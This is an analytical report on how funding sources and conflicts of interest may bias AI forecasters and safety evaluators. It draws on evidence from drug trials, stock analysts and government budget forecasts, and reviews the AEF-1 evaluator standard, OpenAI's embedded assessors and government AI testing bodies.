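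In September 2026 other officials joined in, with the Pentagon posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" and its research chief, Emil Michael, calling the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that critics saw the campaign as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The administration also feared that slowing AI down would hurt the stock market. If that fear is justified, donors who own AI shares are paying for warnings that make them poorer. Officials who believe this can't easily accuse the donors of greed, though they can still call them wrong or fanatical.

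Opponents of AI regulation have plenty of money. Leading the Future's starting fund was about twice the value of all the gifts Epoch has itemized since 2022. Coefficient's estimated $400 million for AI safety in 2025 was larger, but it includes research such as Redwood's, whereas Leading the Future exists to influence elections. Campaign money is the fairer comparison, and during 2026 the advantage shifted toward groups that favor safety rules. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the quarter before the midterm elections, while pro-safety groups had become a major source of funds. Anthropic, itself an AI company, gave one of those groups, Public First Action, $40 million in 2026, while the president of Anthropic's main rival was funding efforts to prevent regulation.

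### Independence as a structure

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a more careful case than Sacks and does not allege a conspiracy. He traced the links that the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which wants companies to admit "meaningfully independent" evaluators, have to AI companies and to charities connected with effective altruism. He found that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities start evaluation groups, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluation groups. Page Hedley, who runs one member organization, had earlier advised OpenAI on policy, directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute.

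Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold theirs. He considers this irrelevant because the public has to judge the funding structure and cannot know anyone's motives. He asks readers to imagine that investors in BP and Shell also funded the charities that set up those companies' inspectors, whom most people would then distrust.

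His links between people and organizations come from documents, including the groups' own staff pages. They show a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, but not that it has changed a finding. For example, Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, and an Anthropic researcher advises it, but it has still issued three downgrades. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* takes the downgrades as a sign that the ratings are not simply friendly. It still objects to the arrangement, on the grounds that anyone testing drugs with an early investor's money would have to disclose it.

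The oil comparison also leaves out what the donors say they want. An oil investor who funded inspectors would presumably hope for mild reports, whereas Moskovitz has publicly asked the company he invested in to slow down. The comparison would fit better if the donors supported only critics the companies could tolerate. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of doing this. She says it refused to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her only evidence is the refusal, and Coefficient could have refused because it thought a halt unwise or the group ineffective. Its reasons for turning down groups like hers might show whether Anthropic shares influence its grants, but foundations seldom publish such reasons.

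## How much do sponsors change findings, where it has been measured?

A refused grant or a donor's shareholding may raise suspicion, but measuring how much funders usually change findings requires comparing many studies of similar questions, some by people with an interest in the answer and some by people without one. Medicine has thousands of such studies, and economists have made the same kind of comparison for stock analysts and government budgets. Most of these comparisons show a bias toward the interested party. The bias is often modest, and among stock analysts it was largest in the judgments that were hardest to check.

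### Drug companies and their trials

The best-known estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence. It combined 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials sponsored by a manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to find that its product worked, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. At that ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to settle whether sponsors affected those findings.

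The sponsored trials did about as well as the others at randomizing patients and reporting all their outcomes, and they reported adequate blinding more often. The bias must therefore come from something that the usual checks miss. One possible source is the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A company can run such a trial perfectly without learning whether a rival's drug is better. Companies may also leave disappointing results unpublished.

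Some of the bias comes in when researchers write up their results. Cochrane found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, showed larger benefits when they had no industry money. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favored the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, a gap small enough to be chance. If the gap is real, the companies may have wanted accurate measurements for themselves before they paid for human trials, but favorable conclusions to show other people.

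The size of the effect depends a good deal on what researchers count. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition studies, which found that those paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favorable rather than unfavorable conclusions. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* reports only 3.2 percent more positive findings in industry-funded work. More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reported that results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials that industry funded alone and in 80 percent of those where it shared the cost.

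Medicine's closest equivalent to a long-range forecast is the cost-effectiveness model, which projects what a drug will cost and how much it will improve health. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that in every model sponsored by a drug company, the company's statin came out as cost-effective. A modeler has to assume how long the benefits last and how many patients keep taking the pills, so a preference can affect the result in more ways than in a trial that counts heart attacks.

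### Agendas are harder to measure

Sponsors' influence on which topics get studied is harder to measure than their influence on results. Researchers can compare the results of two trials of the same drug, but they cannot examine studies that nobody carried out. Fabbri and colleagues approached the problem by counting topics. Among projects that the food industry sponsored, 40 percent looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10 percent at highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. These proportions suit snack companies, but measuring the effect of the funding would also require the proportions in research that the industry did not fund. *The ‘snowball effect’*, on alcohol research, credits Fabbri and colleagues with evidence that sponsors can move whole fields toward commercially useful topics.

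*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) compares researchers with and without ties to industry. Half of the social media research in top journals had such ties, through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and most of those papers did not disclose them. Researchers with ties were less likely to study the effects of platform-wide features. That is influence over which questions get studied, and it suits the companies commercially, although the same pattern could arise if companies chose to fund researchers who already studied other topics.

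Other evidence is mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several studies in which commercial ties did not significantly skew academic agendas. It notes that most of this work relies on interviews, surveys or case studies, and that researchers may not notice what influenced their choice of subject.

### Stock analysts and their banks' clients

Banks employ analysts to forecast companies' profits and advise investors which shares to buy. The same banks earn large fees as underwriters, who sell new shares on a company's behalf. An analyst may therefore have to rate a company whose fees fund part of the analyst's bonus.

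Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts’ earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, studied 2,400 sales of additional shares by publicly traded companies between 1989 and 1994. For each sale with enough data, they paired a forecast by the lead underwriter's analyst with an unconnected analyst's forecast for the same company at nearly the same time.

| Before the share sale | Underwriter's analysts | Unconnected analysts |
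|---|---|---|
| Earnings this year, as a share of the stock price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Earnings next year, as a share of the stock price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Yearly earnings growth over five years | 21.29% | 20.73% |
| Advice to buy | 79.8% | 61.3% |
| Advice to sell | 0.7% | 5.8% |

The two groups made almost the same forecasts for the next two years, which investors could soon check. The underwriters' analysts were slightly more optimistic about five-year growth. A company that earns $1 a share now would earn $2.62 after five years at the growth rate they forecast and $2.56 at the other group's, a difference of about 2 percent. Their advice was far more favorable than the other group's. Advice is harder to score than either forecast because it often has no stated deadline or target.

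Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, followed 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991 and found 214 recommendations to buy. Over the next year, the shares that underwriters' analysts recommended did 5.3 percentage points worse than shares of similar-sized companies, while those that other analysts recommended did 13.1 points better. At 12 of 14 firms, recommendations of other banks' clients did better than recommendations of the firm's own, which suggests that the gap did not arise simply because underwriters employed worse analysts.

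Banks might have pressed their analysts to be kind to clients, or companies might have hired the bank whose analyst sincerely admired them most. Such an analyst would also tend to be too hopeful. There is direct evidence of pressure at Morgan Stanley, where a memo that became public in 1992 stated that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". Lin and McNichols found less direct evidence in share prices. Investors reacted alike to "buy" recommendations from underwriters' analysts and other analysts, but sold more heavily when an underwriter's analyst recommended holding a share, apparently because they understood "hold" as a polite way to say "sell".

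Unlike Michaely and Womack, Lin and McNichols found that investors did no worse by following the underwriters' analysts than by following unconnected ones. The companies they studied had longer public records, which probably made it harder to be wrong about them for long. Both studies may also understate the bias, because the "unconnected" analysts had something to gain too. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* that a bank that has no business with a company today may hope to win some. An AI forecaster that hopes for its first grant from a large donor is in a similar position.

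### Governments forecasting their own budgets

Governments pay for their own budget forecasts and benefit from optimistic ones, since a forecast of shrinking deficits lets them put off spending cuts and tax increases. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that official budget forecasts in 17 European countries were too optimistic by an average of 0.52 percent of GDP one year ahead, 1.29 percent two years ahead and 2.4 percent three years ahead. Frankel's earlier study of 33 countries had found smaller biases of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5 percent over the same periods. According to the Mercatus Center, American forecasts were worse than most, too optimistic by around 3 percent of GDP three years ahead.

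The errors often suited the government's interests. Euro countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. Before the 2008 financial crisis, euro governments only once forecast that they would be over the limit two years later, although they broke it more often than the other countries in the study. Britain and Sweden, which were not trying to join the euro, tended to forecast larger deficits than they ended up with.

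A forecast that turns out too optimistic isn't necessarily biased, because an honest forecaster would have missed the 2008 crisis too. In *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, Frankel and Schreger (2016) therefore compared governments with private forecasters who had predicted the same numbers at about the same time. Two years ahead, governments overestimated economic growth by 1.24 percentage points and private forecasters by 1.11, so private forecasters shared nearly nine tenths of the official error. For budgets, the errors were 1.06 percent of GDP for governments and 0.58 percent for private forecasters.

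Imagine a country with a GDP of €1 trillion, whose government forecasts a deficit of €27 billion in two years' time, safely under the €30 billion limit. With average errors, private forecasters would expect

€27 billion + (1.06% − 0.58%) × €1 trillion ≈ €32 billion

and the actual deficit would be

€27 billion + 1.06% × €1 trillion ≈ €38 billion

The government's interest might explain €5 billion of its €11 billion error, enough to hide a breach of the limit, but it can't explain the other €6 billion, which the private forecasters missed too. Someone who compared the official forecast only with the outcome would have blamed politics for the whole error.

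Independent bodies seem to help. Among euro governments already over the limit, budget forecasts for one year ahead were less over-optimistic, by about 2.7 percent of GDP, in countries where such a body published its own forecast. Frankel and Schreger caution that countries that care about honest forecasts may be more likely to set up these bodies, so the bodies may explain only part of the difference.

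Formal independence did not always keep political bias out of forecasts. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, examined forecasts for 15 European countries by the European Commission and the OECD between 1999 and 2007. The errors of both organizations varied with national elections, as the governments' own errors did. Merola and Pérez think this happened because both organizations relied on governments for inside information. Copying a government's forecast brings in its political bias, but if that bias is smaller than the error from missing information, copying is still more accurate than working alone. A forecaster who wants only to be right will therefore accept some bias. Governments are also members of both organizations and can discuss forecasts with the staff before publication, so they may have applied some pressure as well.

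### What readers do with a funder's name

For *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American doctors summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what its summary disclosed about funding. The 269 doctors who replied could tell more rigorous trials from less rigorous ones. They also trusted a trial less, and were less willing to prescribe the drug, when the summary said a drug company had paid for the trial. According to NEJM Clinician, they had the most confidence in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

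Kesselheim said the doctors discounted industry-funded trials by about the same amount whether the methods were strong or weak (quoted in Medical Xpress, 2012). This worried the researchers, who thought doctors should judge a trial mainly by its methods. But Cochrane's later review supports the doctors' caution. If sponsored trials lean toward the sponsor even when they pass the usual checks for rigor, it makes sense to discount a rigorous one somewhat.

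The discount is still unfair to many individual studies. If one in five sponsored studies exaggerates a benefit by 10 points and readers can't tell which, the best they can do is take 2 points off every study. That puts the four sound studies 2 points too low and leaves the exaggerated one 8 points too high. Disclosure improves readers' judgment on average, but it lowers their trust in good work because they learn who funded a study, not whether its result is exaggerated.

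NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions that the doctors in the experiment knew the trials were invented and the research was about funding disclosures. They may therefore have been warier than they would be at work. Investors, who had their own money at stake, seem to have been less wary. In Michaely and Womack's study, shares rose 2.7 percent around a recommendation from the underwriter's analyst and 4.4 percent around one from any other analyst. The difference could be chance, and even if it was real, it was far smaller than the gap of about 18 percentage points that opened between the two groups over the following year.

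### Money in AI research

Recent studies have measured how much AI research is funded by companies, but not whether the findings favor them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using the funders that each paper acknowledged. Companies had funded about 10 percent of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12 percent were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with public or nonprofit funding and 2 percent of those with no acknowledged funding. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another. Companies may pick the best researchers or make average ones more visible, and citation counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. The Volkswagen Foundation, which had paid for *The Limits to Growth*, also partly funded this study.

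*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of research on AI coding tools, warns about studies by companies that sell them, such as GitHub's trials of its own Copilot assistant. It gives more weight to independently funded work, including METR's, but does not estimate how much the two groups' results differ. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research* argues that company ties matter in research on language software, but its evidence that such ties change results comes from medicine and nutrition.

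None of these studies looks at forecasts or tests whether philanthropic money changes what AI researchers find. Nobody seems to have repeated the doctors experiment using an AI forecast. Researchers could do this cheaply by showing readers the same forecast and varying whether the named funder is an AI company, a foundation or a government.

### What carries over to AI forecasting

AI forecasting is too small a field for medicine's method. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in drug trials, a rise from 60 to 76 percent favorable, researchers would need about

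(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.76 × 0.24) ÷ 0.16² ≈ 130

sponsored reports and another 130 independent ones. The few groups that do most of this work largely share the same donors, so there is hardly anyone to put in the independent column.

The medical estimates also cover a different kind of sponsor. Cochrane compared manufacturers with everyone else, so it counted foundations and governments as independent. Its estimate of 1.27 applies to companies with a product to sell, not to foundations that hope to see their beliefs confirmed. Budget forecasts are a closer match, because a government wants to justify a policy rather than sell a drug. But finance ministers employ their forecasters, while a donor gives money every year or two to people who have other options, so a donor's effect on the forecasts is probably smaller.

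The finding about the European Commission and the OECD applies best to AI forecasting, since it depends on access rather than money. METR relied largely on Anthropic's own figures when it estimated how fast the company was improving its models. If a company's internal figures are biased, an honest evaluator's estimate based on them will be biased in the same direction, even if nobody at the company asks for anything.

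The evidence is mixed on whether sponsors influence distant forecasts more than near ones. Underwriters' analysts were most generous about the long term, and official budget forecasts got worse with every added year, but all forecasters do worse further ahead. The gap between official and private budget forecasts widened from 0.26 percent of GDP at one year to 0.48 at two, while the gap for economic growth did not widen. AI forecasts for 2040 or 2100 leave more room for a funder's preferences than any of these, but no one can yet say whether those preferences have affected the forecasts.

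Researchers can look for bias without waiting until 2040 by comparing forecasts with each other. Frankel and Schreger found that when official forecasts were unusually optimistic compared with private ones, they were more likely to prove too optimistic. A researcher could compare forecasters who share a donor with forecasters who don't, on the same question and the same day. But a gap between the two groups may reflect a difference in knowledge rather than the donor's influence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the experts were closer to the funder's circle than the superforecasters were, and their forecasts of AI progress were more accurate. A funder could run a cleaner test by hiring a few hundred forecasters and telling only half of them, picked at random, who was paying. Any consistent difference between the halves would come from knowing the funder's name, because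 random assignment would have spread prior opinions evenly between them.

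## Which rules have been tried to protect independence?

Until somebody runs that experiment, forecasters and evaluators have to choose safeguards without knowing how much bias each one prevents. Most safeguards block only one way of influencing a study. None of the eight below stops a funder from backing people who already agree with it.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
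| Published donor list | Secret payments | Pressure from donors everyone knows about |
| Limit on any one donor | One donor's threat to leave | Several donors who want the same thing |
| Right to publish | Vetoes and long delays | Redactions, self-censorship and the choice of question |
| Ban on staff shareholdings and recent employment | Personal profit from a finding | Friendships, future jobs and donors' own shares |
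| Recusal | A conflicted person's vote or authorship | Colleagues' wish to please that person |
| Endowment | The threat not to renew a grant | The founder's choice of mission and first trustees |
| Pooled fund | Direct bargaining between payer and recipient | The preferences of whoever runs the pool |
| Public money | Private donors' interests | Politicians' interests and yearly budget votes |

### Limits, endowments and pools

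Publishing a donor list costs almost nothing, but limiting the share that one donor may give can cost an organization most of its income. Epoch AI's itemized gifts total $50.1 million, of which $47.8 million came from Coefficient Giving. Its other donors together gave about $2.2 million. If Epoch AI had never let one donor supply more than half of the total, it could have accepted only about $2.2 million from Coefficient Giving, and its total would have been $4.4 million. Such a limit is practical only when other donors are ready to give, and organizations that already have many donors have the least need for it.

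An endowment frees an institution from asking for renewals, as it did the Volkswagen Foundation, but it ties up a lot of money. If METR put all of the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in six months of 2026 into an endowment and spent 4 percent a year, it would have $2.8 million annually. Donors who expect AI to change the world within a decade will probably want METR to spend the money sooner.

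The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rely on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. If the clearinghouse also assigned the work, a company could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. But the clearinghouse's managers would decide who counts as a good evaluator. In Holman and Bruner's simulation of a research community, an independent funder that backed the most productive researchers often backed people whom a company had made productive.

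### The evaluators' own standard

The most detailed set of rules for AI evaluators is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on December 4, 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), and so did SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. Most of the people who wrote the rules therefore also have to follow them.

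SecureBio groups the requirements under five headings and explains how it meets each one:

- **Access.** It asks for models close to the version the public will use, and reports when it got too little access to judge them.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It discloses who paid, refuses money that depends on the result, and lets no AI developer control its work.
- **Autonomy.** It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions.
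- **Transparency.** It describes its tests and results in enough detail for readers to interpret them.
- **Sensitive information.** It may withhold dangerous or confidential material, but says whether the gaps affect its conclusions. A developer cannot remove a result because it is unflattering.

These rules allow evaluators to take company money. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its tests, accepts nothing from others, and discloses which arrangement applied. Its disclosure rule would have prevented the secrecy over who paid for FrontierMath. SecureBio has also added its own rules that would have addressed OpenAI's access to the answers. It keeps some test tasks entirely private, gives companies no solutions to the others, and forbids them to train on any of its tests.

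AEF-1 includes a checklist that evaluators fill in about their own work. One question is whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company being tested or a direct competitor. A checklist lets readers compare several reports in a few minutes, but they learn only what its questions cover.

The requirement to explain redactions also has limits. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR could tell readers that the company had removed most of the key evidence, but it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders who saw it might have reached a different conclusion from METR's.

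### Bak-Coleman's objections

After Joe Bak-Coleman published his first criticism of the forum in November 2026, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. On December 3 he called it "Swiss cheese" and complained that it ran to about 19 pages without discussing the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers conflicts of interest in about a page.

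Bak-Coleman's simplest objection is to the words "at the same time" in the employment question, which let an evaluator truthfully answer "no" the week after leaving the company. *PNAS*, a general science journal, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. Bak-Coleman found a researcher who had advised OpenAI on the risk that its models might persuade people, is listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o safety document, and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of that model.

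He is right, and the forum could fix most of the problem by adding a few words to the question. The journal rule requires disclosure, so a similar rule for evaluators would not keep former employees out of the field. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which partly makes up for the narrow question. METR disclosed that one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, although the checklist had no question about job offers.

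AEF-1 also bars the company under test from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. The evaluator only has to disclose a competitor's stake. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named it as an assessor in November 2026. No public information shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, or whether it still holds the shares. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule than AEF-1 for their treatment-guideline panels. A panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

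Bak-Coleman illustrates the other gaps with a story about a brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation group that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a much better paid job. He also fears that the company will never invite him back if his report is harsh. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

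The forum could add questions about relatives and whether a major donor owns shares in the company under test. Donors might refuse to answer, but the evaluator could report the refusal. The wish to be invited back is harder to address. Every evaluator has it, so disclosing it tells readers nothing new. Only a right of access that the company cannot withdraw would remove it.

The medical rules also differ from AI evaluators' checklists in who applies them. A journal editor can reject a paper after reading its disclosures, and a guideline panel can take away a member's vote. When an AI evaluator publishes its own checklist, readers must decide how much the answers matter.

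### The letter and OpenAI's first assessors

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies backed the idea of embedding outside evaluators in their companies. One of them, OpenAI's Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several other signatories run organizations that companies might choose as evaluators, so they stood to gain from the idea.

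The letter objects to payment that depends on the findings and to other significant business between companies and their evaluators, but it does not ask companies to stop paying evaluators. It also calls for protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Such funding would reduce the pressure on evaluators to please the company, though they could still lose their access.

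On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers. The table compares some of the letter's requests with the terms OpenAI and its assessors have described.

| Request in the letter | OpenAI's first terms |
|---|---|
| Several organizations with different expertise | Four assessors |
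| Access like that of senior employees | Selected models, records and staff |
| Editorial control | Transluce controls its report, subject to OpenAI's restrictions |
| Redactions only to protect certain critical interests | OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove OpenAI's intellectual property and other non-public information from its report |
| Direct contact with the board | Transluce can go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get its full report |

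OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and provides devices and a place to work, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire's role is harder to classify because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but under the letter's conditions readers would still need to know what business the two companies do together.

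OpenAI controls most of the decisions. It must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

Under the strictest limit on publication, Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about it. Those results could be the most valuable part of the work, because outsiders can already test released models, though with less access. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm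 something, Apollo can report the refusal.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how the company behaved, which readers may need before the company has fixed anything.

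Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance. The claim about standards is true only in a narrow sense, since Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1.

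Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz's conclusion seems fair: OpenAI chose good assessors but did not keep Altman's promise. The work is still substantial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR put into its November assessment of Anthropic.

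The pilots are temporary, however. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and the two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details. Transluce may therefore be writing its report on the pilot while it negotiates access for the next assessment, the situation Bak-Coleman warned about.

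### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models itself and also gives grants to outside groups, including METR. It belongs to a network of government institutes that met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice guidance around the same time. AISI (2026) says the guidance is meant to support third-party evaluators. Evaluators will have this guidance as well as a standard they wrote themselves.

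The European AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models under EU law, has a small contract with METR and has bought technical advice from Epoch. It also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence required of outside evaluators, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and require its developer to provide access. Unlike METR and Transluce, these experts would not depend on the company's goodwill, but they would depend on the Commission to appoint them.

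Public testers have to adapt when governments change their priorities. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These changes affected the testers' agendas rather than their findings, but an outside group relying on a grant for bias research would have been affected quickly. Governments also want AI companies to invest in their countries, which gives them a reason to prefer mild reports.

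METR would probably survive the loss of its European contract because it has other money. A government institute that relied on one yearly appropriation would be as vulnerable to a funding cut as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was.

### Two old cases under the new rules

AEF-1 covers tests of AI systems, but its conditions can also be applied to older research, such as Hudson's paper on low-cost fallout shelters. The Office of Civil Defense was paying Hudson for advice on the agency's own program. If the agency is treated as the AI company, the contract would not meet the condition on publication, because the agency delayed the paper for more than a year and a half after first approving it. Under AEF-1, Hudson could have published the paper in 1965 after removing anything secret.

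The contract protected Hudson's independence better in money and methods. The agency reimbursed Hudson's costs and paid a fixed fee whatever the paper concluded, and Hudson's researchers mostly chose what to study. Asking about jobs and shareholdings would not have revealed that the agency had picked Herman Kahn for views he already held, or improved the reports that officials found stale.

The Volkswagen Foundation's grant for *The Limits to Growth* meets more of the conditions. It was a fixed sum, the trustees set no terms about the conclusions, and they had ruled out further funding. But the year's delay in publishing the technical papers would have violated AEF-1.

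It is less certain that the rules would have exposed Eduard Pestel's two roles, as a trustee of the foundation and a member of the Club of Rome. The general rule on conflicts should have revealed them, but the checklist question about employment covers only the people doing the evaluation, and Pestel was not on the research team. No question about jobs or payments would have revealed that, four months before the foundation approved the main grant, Club members had seen Jay Forrester's simulations end in collapse.
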